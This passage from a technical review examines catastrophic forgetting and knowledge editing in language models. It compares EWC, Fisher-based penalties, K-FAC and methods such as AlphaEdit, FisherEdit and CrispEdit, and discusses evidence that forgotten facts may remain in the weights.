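| TriviaQA with the source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
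| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Removing the flat directions stopped most recitation, including of quotations not used to choose the settings. Recall of facts and arithmetic suffered much more than logic. The model could still answer most of the trivia questions when the source text was in the prompt, so the damage was mainly to recall from its weights. BalancedSubnet harmed factual recall far less, with a similar loss of general performance, which suggests that the flat directions matter for facts in particular.

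In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model memorises such sums or computes them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. In either case, the loss would look flat along the relevant directions in weight space when averaged over many inputs.

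Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. Across 26 relations, accuracy on the most common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent of its original value. The ranking of relations from common to rare is approximate because it is based on results from an earlier model trained on different text.

A test on an image classifier was cleaner because the experimenters had created the memorised items themselves, by giving 10 per cent of the training images random labels. Removing the flat directions from two layers cut recall of those labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. The model then gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of the same images, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

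Removing the smallest singular components of the weights, which needs no curvature estimate, suppressed recitation in the 7-billion-weight model about as well as the K-FAC edit did. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers to edit by trying many combinations and keeping those that best suppressed recitation. These layers come well after the ones where Nanda and colleagues found the lookup of athletes' sports, so the edit may have disrupted a late step in recall and left the earlier steps intact.

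### What averaging does to EWC

EWC averages in the same way, so its importance values should be higher for parameters that many examples use. *AI Engram* (2026), which searches for traces of particular memories in trained models, derives a simple version of this. If the loss is equally sensitive to all of a layer's outputs, the K-FAC penalty takes the same form as ROME's, so it penalises changes most along input directions that occur often and least along rare ones.

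The formula from the first example with two weights shows how much this could matter. Suppose the new data pull equally on the shared direction and on one item's private direction, and λF is 9 for the shared direction and 0.009 for the private one. The weights then move 0.10 of the way to the new target along the shared direction and 0.99 of the way along the private one. Multiplying λ by 1,000 would reduce the private movement to 0.10, but it would also almost completely stop movement along the shared direction.

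The low Fisher information estimate is accurate, because losing one item in 1,000 adds very little to the average loss, which is what EWC is designed to preserve. A developer who cares about each fact separately would have to give rare facts extra weight in the average.

The diagonal approximation can protect private directions by accident. Suppose two weights have a shared direction (1, 1) with curvature 1 and a private direction (1, −1) with curvature 0.001. The diagonal importance of each weight is then about 0.5, so the penalty along the private direction is roughly 500 times too high, which protects a rare fact stored along that direction. A more accurate curvature estimate would remove this protection, so replacing the diagonal with K-FAC could improve EWC on broad skills but make it worse on rare facts.

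Some newer methods deliberately update weights in flat directions. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines both learning and unlearning to directions with low K-FAC curvature. Under the K-FAC model, a weight change ΔW then raises the average loss on the data the method aims to preserve by at most ½κ‖ΔW‖², where κ is the highest curvature the method allows. *CGaLore* (2026) steers updates the same way in speech recognition models, using a sample of the original data because the full set is too large. If the Goodfire result holds more widely, these methods direct new learning into the part of the weights that rare facts depend on most.

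Curvature is also an imperfect guide to how well a model has memorised a single item. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how sharply the loss changes when the input image, rather than the weights, changes. This curvature helped detect when a model as a whole had begun to memorise, but it could not show how many copies of a given image were in the training set.

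Merullo and colleagues did not train their models on new data or test EWC, so the claim that averaging makes EWC lose rare facts remains an inference. Setting components to zero is also a much larger change than EWC's approximation is meant to describe. In the experiment with 100 sets of facts, EWC helped less with random symbols than with facts in ordinary language, which have more in common with one another. However, the fixed λ and the unpredictable keys could explain that difference equally well.

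OLMo's public training data would allow a direct test. An experimenter could count how often each fact's subject and object occur together in that data, then train the model on new text with and without EWC. Comparing runs that learned the new text equally well would show how much the penalty helps common and rare facts. Testing both the diagonal and K-FAC versions would show whether the cruder diagonal estimate protects rare facts by accident.

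## Fisher importance inside knowledge editing

Knowledge editing tests Fisher importance on individual facts. An editing method has to insert one answer without changing thousands of others, and two recent methods use the diagonal Fisher or K-FAC to protect those others.

### Damage from many edits

ROME can insert one fact, and MEMIT can insert a large batch, with limited side effects. These side effects build up when edits are made in sequence, because each edit changes weights that earlier edits altered.

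Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in sequence. They used the same three measures as the ROME tests, calling them efficacy (the edited prompt), generalisation (paraphrases) and specificity (similar subjects). With MEMIT, efficacy ended at only 65.7 per cent, and specificity fell from 89.5 to 51.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. MEMIT did better on GPT-J, with 98.6 per cent efficacy and 63.6 per cent specificity.

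Edited models also lose general skills. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to apply 3,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B. The model's MMLU score fell from 69.5 to 24.6 per cent, about what guessing among four options gives, and its score on mathematics word problems fell from 73.5 per cent to zero.

Fang and colleagues blame overfitting. They argue that existing editing methods put too much weight on fitting the new facts, so each batch of edits pushes the model's internal vectors further from their usual distribution.

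### Three ways to penalise a change

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and FisherEdit all add a change Δ to the second MLP matrix W in a few layers. In sequential editing, all three try to make the following small:

‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖²

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, E holds the output changes required to store those facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of facts inserted in earlier batches. The methods differ in how they protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

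MEMIT adds the term ‖ΔK₀‖², where K₀ holds keys computed from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts. With C = K₀K₀ᵀ, this equals

‖ΔK₀‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Cⱼₖ Δᵢⱼ Δᵢₖ

where i runs over the layer's outputs, and j and k run over its inputs.

AlphaEdit drops this term and multiplies Δ by a projector P, which removes every eigenvector direction of C with an eigenvalue above 0.01. This preserves the layer's responses to the background keys only approximately, because the remaining eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. If they were, ΔPK₀ would be zero and the responses would not change.

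FisherEdit uses EWC's penalty:

λ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

Unlike in EWC, Δ is the change made by the current batch, not the total change since editing began. If ten batches each move a weight by d in the same direction, FisherEdit's penalties add up to 10λFd², whereas a penalty centred on the original weight would reach 100λFd².

The MEMIT term keeps the joint effects of different inputs, through the entries Cⱼₖ with j ≠ k, while the diagonal Fisher drops them. The term also matches, up to scale, a K-FAC penalty whose output matrix G is the identity. This match follows from the definitions, and *AI Engram* derives a similar result for ROME. Ikram and colleagues write AlphaEdit's constraint as a Kronecker product with an identity matrix, which is close to the same result.

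A small example shows what each method misses. It uses a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, and a single background key (1, 1). The model's answer depends only on the first output, with a gradient of 2. The table omits constant factors such as λ.

| Change to the matrix | Full Fisher | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Diagonal Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) in the first row | 16 | 4 | removed | 8 |
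| (1, −1) in the first row | 0 | 0 | kept | 8 |
| (1, 1) in the second row | 0 | 4 | removed | 0 |

The second and third changes are harmless. The diagonal Fisher penalises the second because it ignores how the inputs combine. MEMIT penalises the third, and AlphaEdit removes it, because neither method accounts for which outputs matter. K-FAC with both its matrices would match the full Fisher here.

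### How far AlphaEdit's protection goes

In the test of 2,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit reached 98.9 per cent efficacy, 94.2 per cent generalisation and 67.9 per cent specificity. These scores were far better than MEMIT's, but specificity was still 21.6 points lower than before editing.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48 and 50 per cent in all four models they tested. By 10,000 it had risen to 97.8 per cent in GPT-J and 69.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B, which is hard to explain if damage simply accumulates. Suresh and Hariharan say GPT-J's recovery could be an evaluation error. General knowledge declined more steadily, with Llama-3-8B's MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

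AlphaEdit also did badly on two newer models. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 48.9 per cent on Phi-3 and 45.3 per cent on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that differences in how these models' layers are built may break the method's assumptions.

### What makes AlphaEdit work

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit succeeds mostly because of a simpler part of its formula, a penalty λ‖ΔP‖² on the size of the change. They found that only a few dozen directions exceeded the eigenvalue threshold in Llama-3-8B, so the projector was almost the identity matrix.

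That is weak evidence by itself, because the removed directions are the ones most active on background text. A projector that removes 50 of 10,000 directions has diagonal entries averaging 0.995, even if those 50 account for most of the layer's activity.

Their ablations are more direct. Removing the projector hardly changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity over most of the range of λ, but changing λ had a large effect on all three. With λ = 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, while with λ of at least 10⁻³ they stayed bounded.

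Yang and colleagues also lowered the eigenvalue threshold so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply, presumably because the edit needed some of the removed directions. Ikram and colleagues had already described this trade-off, arguing that AlphaEdit's edits succeed only with a loose approximation of the null space, which degrades some of the model's general skills.

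Two other results suggest that the projector does matter at some settings. With λ = 10⁻³, AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama was 74.95 per cent. Setting every Fisher value in FisherEdit to one gives the same objective as AlphaEdit without its projector, and this version scored 72.22 per cent at the same λ. The 2.7-point gap comes from single runs, but it is larger than most differences between AlphaEdit and FisherEdit.

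### FisherEdit's method and results

Yang and colleagues computed the empirical Fisher from 1,000 MMLU questions, following Šliogeris and colleagues' work on Gemma2. They squared each question's gradient separately, so gradients with opposite signs did not cancel, as they can in the batched shortcut. They needed Fisher values only for the matrices they edited, in layers 4 to 8.

Since every weight has its own importance value, the method solves for each row of Δ separately:

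δᵢ = eᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹

Here δᵢ and eᵢ are row i of Δ and E, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's Fisher values.

Suppose a row has two weights with importance 9 and 0.1, the new key is (1, 1), and the output must rise by 1. With λ = 0.001 and no earlier edits, the formula changes the weights by 0.011 and 0.989. Nearly all of the change is in the unimportant weight, and the output still rises by 0.9999. In the first EWC example, protecting a weight held back the new task because each weight had its own target. Here only the sum of the two changes matters, so protecting the important weight barely interferes with storing the new fact.

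The main test made 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and evaluated them all after the last batch. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FisherEdit | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 100.00 | 64.15 | 66.36 |
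| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FisherEdit | 99.90 | 71.08 | 66.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.48 | 75.84 | 72.76 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | FisherEdit | 99.38 | 79.53 | 73.33 |

Specificity is the measure closest to forgetting, and FisherEdit's advantage there is small. On Llama, it nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the edits in shuffled orders. FisherEdit averaged 73.91 per cent and AlphaEdit 73.75. FisherEdit kept its lead in generalisation, at 92.68 per cent against 90.17, but generalisation measures how well the model learned the new facts. Part of the original specificity gap came from λ, since AlphaEdit's score rose from 73.25 to 74.95 per cent when it used the same λ as FisherEdit.

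FisherEdit showed its clearest gain in preservation on Ripple, a dataset used to test whether a model retains other facts about the edited subject. On Olmo, specificity was 42.3 per cent with FisherEdit and 33.4 per cent with AlphaEdit. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 51.1 and 45.7 per cent.

After the CounterFact edits, Llama's scores also stayed stable on six benchmarks of general skills, covering code, science, common sense and instruction following, while AlphaEdit noticeably lowered its scores on code and graduate-level science. None of the six is MMLU, so they avoid the overlap that weakened one of the Gemma2 results. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity too, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On Wikipedia articles, it rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, a smaller increase than with AlphaEdit.

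FisherEdit took less time as well. Preparing the Fisher values took about 18 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's projector.

### Do the Fisher values matter?

Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama by replacing some or all of the values. In the masking tests, they set the chosen values to the layer's median.

| Importance values | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
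| Full Fisher diagonal | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |
| Highest 1% masked | 99.49 | 90.87 | 74.03 |
| Highest 10% masked | 99.38 | 91.03 | 73.50 |
| All but the highest 10% masked | 99.69 | 91.49 | 74.29 |
| All set to one | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |

Setting every Fisher value to one lowered specificity by 3.5 points and left the other two scores almost unchanged. This comparison may confound where the penalty falls with how strong it is. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found that raw Fisher values can be tiny in BERT, and Yang and colleagues do not describe any rescaling. The same λ could therefore impose a much larger total penalty when every value is one.

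Masking the highest 1 per cent is a cleaner test because it leaves the other 99 per cent unchanged. It removed nearly half the specificity advantage over equal values, so those weights seem to matter for preserving other facts.

In a further test, replacing the Fisher values with random values between 0 and 1 made all three scores worse, and generalisation fell to 85.7 per cent. The formula shifts changes towards weights assigned low values, so random values near zero would cause large changes to arbitrary weights. Randomly shuffling the real Fisher values would have been a stricter control.

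The Fisher values needed little data and were stable. Estimating them from 50 questions gave an average score of 87.9 per cent over the three measures, compared with 88.7 per cent from 1,000 questions. After 1,000 edits, between 72 and 75 per cent of the weights that had been in each layer's top tenth were still in it. Updating the values after every batch brought no improvement.

### CrispEdit and the K-FAC version

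CrispEdit keeps the joint terms that FisherEdit drops. It fine-tunes five MLP matrices on the new facts but restricts every training step to directions with low K-FAC curvature, estimated from Wikipedia text. To do this, it splits each gradient matrix into the same kind of components Merullo and colleagues used and sets to zero those whose curvature exceeds a threshold. CrispEdit therefore stores new facts in the kind of low-curvature directions whose contents Merullo and colleagues removed.

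Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's ideal constraint is stricter than one based on the layer's exact curvature. If a change leaves the layer's output the same for every background input, it can't alter the model's answers on those inputs, so it has zero curvature. But a change with zero curvature can still alter the layer's output, because later layers may cancel the difference. In the earlier two-by-two example, AlphaEdit removes the harmless change to the second row, but a curvature constraint allows it.

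The tests used 3,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A second language model judged whether the edited model's written answers were correct, which is a stricter test than comparing the probabilities of two answers. The table's first two columns give the percentage of new facts the model answered correctly, with and without a short instruction to answer the question. Adam-NSCL also fine-tunes with projected steps, but bases the projection only on the layer's inputs.

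| Method | New facts, with instruction | New facts, without | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.3 | 1.6 | 67.4 | 18.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 19.1 | 1.7 | 68.6 | 16.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |

CrispEdit preserved mathematics and MMLU far better than AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit still did better on new facts without the instruction, and its lead was larger on WikiBigEdit, another editing dataset, where it scored 73.9 per cent against 28.4. The gap between CrispEdit and Adam-NSCL suggests that K-FAC's output matrix is important, although the methods also differ in other settings. Results from a small image network that learned to classify clothing after digits support this. K-FAC gave nearly as good a trade-off as the exact curvature, and projections based only on inputs did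 worse.

Like FisherEdit, CrispEdit needs little background data to preserve general skills; about 100 samples were enough. But each benchmark used only 200 questions, so a score near 75 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. The benchmarks also measure broad skills, so they might not reveal damage to rare facts stored in flat directions.

Yang and colleagues argue that hard cut-offs like CrispEdit's can remove directions that an edit needs, and present their graded penalty as the alternative. Their experiments don't include CrispEdit, so they don't show whether the diagonal Fisher or K-FAC protects facts better.

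### What editing adds to the case for EWC

FisherEdit shows that a diagonal Fisher penalty can give separate facts some protection under favourable conditions. The editor changes only five matrices, using an exact formula, and can choose among many weights when storing each new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, can change every weight over thousands of steps, and a diagonal penalty can fail to penalise coordinated changes across layers.

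FisherEdit writes each new fact at the last subject token in layers 4 to 8, but it protects old facts without locating them. It does this using general exam questions, which probably mention few of the subjects in the specificity test. This protection has a modest effect. Llama-3-8B had a specificity of 89.5 per cent before editing in tests by Fang and colleagues, and about 74 to 76 per cent after FisherEdit's edits, though the two experiments used slightly different models and sets of facts.

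FisherEdit retains its own earlier edits much better, with 99.9 per cent efficacy over the whole sequence. The Fisher values probably aren't responsible, since AlphaEdit does equally well without them. Both methods store a key for every inserted fact in each edited layer and penalise changes to the layer's output for that key. They resemble replay more than EWC in that they keep a record of each fact they protect. The record grows with every edit, and Yang and colleagues identify the growing resources needed to use it as an obstacle to longer sequences. To protect the facts a model learned in its original training, a developer would need keys for those too, and nobody has a complete list of them.

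## Facts that seem forgotten but remain in the weights

The experiments so far count a fact as forgotten when the model stops giving the right answer. Training may have overwritten the weights that link the Space Needle to Seattle, which is lost storage. Or the link may survive, but training has changed something else the model needs to turn it into an answer, which is lost access. A penalty on the weights that store each fact won't prevent lost access.

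Suppose a model scores the possible completions of "The Space Needle is in the city of" as 8 for Seattle, 3 for Boston and 2 for Rome. If new training adds 7 to Rome's score on every prompt, the model answers Rome. Seattle still leads Boston by 5, and subtracting the 7 restores the right answer. But if training pushes Boston above Seattle on this prompt alone, no correction shared with other prompts can restore Seattle as the answer.

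Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a collapse in accuracy can come mostly from lost access to facts that are still in the weights. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. Even at the end of training on the new people, brief retraining on half of the old questions was enough for the model to answer about 96 per cent of the other half correctly. The retraining questions did not contain those answers, so the weights must still have held them.

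### Recall that returns without replay

In that experiment, the old answers came back only after some training on old questions. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where old answers return while the model trains only on new facts.

Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the possible values of each attribute were split into two halves. An eight-layer transformer learned the attributes of 2,000 people whose values came from one half (group A) and 2,000 whose values came from the other (group B). It then trained on 500 new people whose values all came from group B's half.

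Recall of group B changed little at first. Recall of group A fell to 53 per cent by step 30, climbed back to 93 per cent, and then declined slowly to 75 per cent. In a version of the transformer without MLP layers, recall of group A fell further, to 12 per cent at its lowest point. Even then, the model ranked the right answer first among the answers in group A's half for 86 per cent of group A's facts, so most errors occurred because an answer from the other half ranked higher.

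When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing. With MLP layers, it was still 94 per cent after 1,000 steps.

### Why the old answers disappear together

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small network that links keys to values, much like the matrix that ROME edits. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

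where μ is a direction that all the facts share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to this fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions with the same wording, such as "The hometown of … is", would have a large shared part. The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector, rescales that vector to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix to score every answer. Transformers contain the same kind of rescaling, called normalisation.

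Each new fact pushes the hidden vector of every old fact in proportion to the overlap of their keys, which is about α for any pair. To a good approximation, the hidden vector hₐ of an old fact moves at the rate

dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. This expression is the same for every old fact, so their hidden vectors all move together. At first the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers, while the right answers all lie in one half. The errors therefore agree on making that half more likely, and group A's answers lose to it. If the new answers come from both halves, these pushes largely cancel.

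The shared push also acts much faster than the model learns any one fact. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the push affects every hidden vector with weight 0.5, while the error on a single new fact affects its own vector with weight 1/128.

Normalisation explains why recall returns. As the shared part of a hidden vector grows, rescaling to a fixed length shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. If the individual part has length 1 and the shared part grows from 0 to 3, the individual part falls to 0.32 after rescaling. This initially helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned those facts, the shrinking hurts, and training withdraws the shift. For a shift of length s and individual parts of length σ, the rate of change is

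ds/dt ∝ σγ_sh − sγ_ind

Here γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers for the new facts over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Early in training γ_ind is negative, so the shift grows. Later γ_sh is close to zero and γ_ind is positive, so the shift shrinks and the old answers reappear. Without normalisation, the small network never recovered the old answers.

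The slow decline has a different cause. Each old fact also receives small pushes of its own, because its individual direction overlaps slightly with those of the new facts. Nothing in the equations reverses these pushes, so they accumulate.

The larger transformers behaved as this account predicts. In the version without MLP layers, recall of old facts reached its lowest point between steps 34 and 100 across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, but the model had always learned between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts by then. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in answer scores shared by old facts about the same attribute, recall at the lowest point rose from 53 to 99 per cent in the version with MLP layers.

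They located the shift by resetting one group of weights at a time. With MLP layers present, the MLP weights and the attention weights that carry content each accounted for nearly half of the shift. The weights that determine where attention goes accounted for 3 per cent. The model still extracted information from the same token positions, but the content it extracted and added had changed.

### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

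A pretrained model answers questions worded in many different ways, so there is no single set of hidden vectors to average. Palit and colleagues therefore edited the weights of OLMo 2 1B, which has about 1 billion of them. They tracked 422 CounterFact facts, 87 per cent of which the model initially recalled, and trained it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones.

For each of 112 weight matrices, they took the total change since training began and removed its largest singular component, the product of one column and one row that accounts for more of the change than any other. This component typically made up about 15 per cent of the change's squared size. The table shows recall, in per cent, before and after this edit.

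| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts after edit | New facts learned | New facts after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. The edit also removed some of the new learning, so it might just have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing edited and unedited models that had learned the same number of new facts. When both recalled 34 per cent of the facts about real products, the edited model recalled 88 per cent of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73 per cent.

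Without the edit, recall recovered only for the invented people, and only partly by step 400. The names of real products hint at who makes them, as a car's name can suggest its carmaker. Palit and colleagues argue that the shared direction therefore stays useful for the new facts and training never removes it. This explanation is less certain than the result of the edit, because the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways and the evidence comes from a single model.

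### Twenty invented facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of facts that a model could no longer use. They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time, merging a LoRA update into the weights after each. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could state each fact, apply it or combine it with other knowledge, and strict scoring required the exact conclusion.

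When every fact was a single statement repeated in two formats, the final model answered 1 per cent of the questions about the first nineteen facts. When each fact came with 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46 per cent. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model and then ten others, varying the training in each stage separately to see which stage mattered. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact, in per cent.

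| Training of the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Retention depended almost entirely on how the model was trained on the later facts. Weight change may explain part of this, because repeating one sentence moved the weights further than training on varied examples for the same number of steps.

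After the twenty repeated-statement writes, the model answered every question about a fact wrongly in 54 cases across three runs. O'Neill and colleagues compared the log-probability of each fact's statement with its values before and just after the fact was written. In the median case, 69 per cent of the original gain in log-probability remained. Of the wrong answers about these facts, 68.8 per cent contained material from a fact written later. This resembles the shift towards new answers that Palit and colleagues found.

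The 69 per cent is weaker evidence of intact storage than it sounds, because log-probabilities compress large differences in probability. If writing a fact raised the log-probability of its statement from −40 to −10, keeping 69 per cent of the gain would leave it at −19.3, making the statement about 11,000 times less likely than just after the write. Part of the remaining gain could also come from familiarity with this kind of sentence. A comparison with statements of similar facts that the model never trained on would help test this. O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence for lost access indirect, since they did not recover the missing answers.

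They also tested whether later updates erase earlier ones by reusing the same directions, which O-LoRA's penalty discourages. Accuracy on questions that required applying or combining facts was 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without it, a difference too small over three runs to show a benefit. The updates barely overlapped even without the penalty, which reduced their average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Considerable forgetting therefore occurred even though the updates were nearly orthogonal, and making them more orthogonal could not remove much interference.

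### When a model runs out of room

Some lost facts really are overwritten. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can hold 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes.

They trained models of this size on English text and then on Spanish. One had seen 20 tokens per weight during its original training, about 120 million in all. Another had seen 17,000 per weight, or about 100 billion. During the Spanish training, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on text that it had generated itself beforehand:

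L = L_new + λ KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

The KL divergence is zero when the old and new models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. With this penalty, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could improve at one only by getting worse at the other. When Marek and colleagues made the penalty strong, small or heavily trained models missed the Spanish target. When the penalty was weak, these models reached the target but forgot much of their English.

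The KL penalty worked well when the model had capacity to spare. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself almost eliminated the forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on text from another developer's training data, but ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes the model learn a new distribution, while the KL penalty only preserves its existing predictions.

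For a small weight change δ, the divergence in the KL penalty is approximately ½δᵀFδ, which is EWC's penalty with the full Fisher information matrix instead of its diagonal. Marek and colleagues did not test EWC, but their results suggest that its aim of keeping old predictions stable is sound and that much of its difficulty comes from its approximations. However, most of their models had fewer than 50 million weights, and the study measured average performance, so the models could still have lost rare facts.

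A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why a model with 4 billion weights lost twenty facts, since it could hold at least 8 billion bits by the same estimate. The experiment with 100 sets of facts also required only a tiny fraction of the model's total capacity. But nobody has measured how much unused capacity those models had.

### How to tell lost access from lost storage

A single accuracy score can't separate the two, but other measurements can.

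| Test | Result if access was lost | Result if the fact was overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the right answer against others of the same kind that the new facts don't use | It stays first | It falls |
| Retrain on other old facts, then ask about this one | The answer returns | The answer stays lost |
| Remove the change that old facts have in common | The answer returns | The answer stays lost |

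The retraining test needs separate facts for training and testing, as Zheng and colleagues did, because a model retrained on the tested facts may just learn them again. Even with separate facts, a failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone, since a different prompt or longer retraining might still retrieve it.

Both kinds of loss can also affect the same fact. If Seattle leads by 6, and a shared shift reduces that lead by 4 and a change specific to this fact reduces it by 3, Seattle is no longer the top answer, though neither change would have been enough alone. Palit and colleagues found this pattern in their transformers, where the shift left many old answers with only a small lead and smaller changes to individual facts eliminated it.

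In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt until much later in training. The time to the first loss varied inversely with the learning rate, and the time to the second varied with its inverse square. A learning rate ten times lower would make the first loss take 10 times as long and the second 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the second loss to random variation between training batches, which keeps shifting the weights even after the model has adapted to the new data.

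A second transformer, trained on English and French and then on English alone, followed a similar course. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. If French returned to the training data before the model's internal representations of French had deteriorated, the model recovered at once. Once they had deteriorated, relearning was much slower.

### Whether EWC can protect access

EWC can protect any weight that affects the model's output on the sample of old data, so it could protect the weights used to access facts as well as those that store them. Access weights should be easier to cover than individual facts, because a shift that hides thousands of answers affects almost any sample of old questions. For the same reason, averaging over examples doesn't dilute their importance. If EWC preserves broad skills partly by protecting access, that would explain why small and loosely matched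 samples are enough.

The most direct test, in which Zheng and colleagues compared EWC with several alternatives on their invented biographies, gave discouraging results. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on the new people.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC, λ = 10⁶ | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| EWC, λ = 10⁷ | 9.3 | 94.4 |
| Input embeddings and lowest seven layers frozen, with early stopping | 44.2 | 99.9 |
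| Replay of 20 per cent of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

EWC barely helped at the lower strength, and at the higher strength it impaired new learning without preserving the old answers. Freezing the lowest layers worked much better, so fixing the right weights can preserve some access. Zheng and colleagues found that the Fisher values corresponded only weakly to where the harmful changes occurred in the network, and concluded that EWC failed to identify the lowest layers as important.

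The diagonal approximation could explain such a failure. Suppose that in the small network of Palit and colleagues, α = 0.5, keys have 128 entries, and μ is spread evenly over those entries. The average of kkᵀ, which is the matrix A in K-FAC, measures how heavily the old facts use each input direction. The following values come from the definitions and are not a published result.

| Input direction | Full matrix | Diagonal only |
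|---|---|---|
| Shared by all facts | 0.504 | 0.0078 |
| A typical direction at right angles to it | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |

The full matrix penalizes a change along the shared direction about 129 times as much as an equal change along another direction. The diagonal penalizes both equally, so its penalty on the shared shift is about 65 times too small. K-FAC keeps the off-diagonal entries of A, so it should protect access much better, even if it gives less protection to rare facts. Testing both versions of EWC on the biographies would show whether it does.

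A penalty that pulls every weight equally towards its old value may protect stored knowledge better than the model's ability to retrieve it. When Luo and colleagues added such a penalty, the models stopped producing the missing rules just as quickly as they had without it, but the penalty slowed the later damage to their internal representations and could even prevent it. A quadratic penalty pulls only weakly near the old weights, so a small early change can stop the model from retrieving an answer before the penalty has much effect. The comparison with facts is imperfect, because training on half the rules directly discourages use of the others, whereas learning about new people doesn't require a model to stop recalling old ones.

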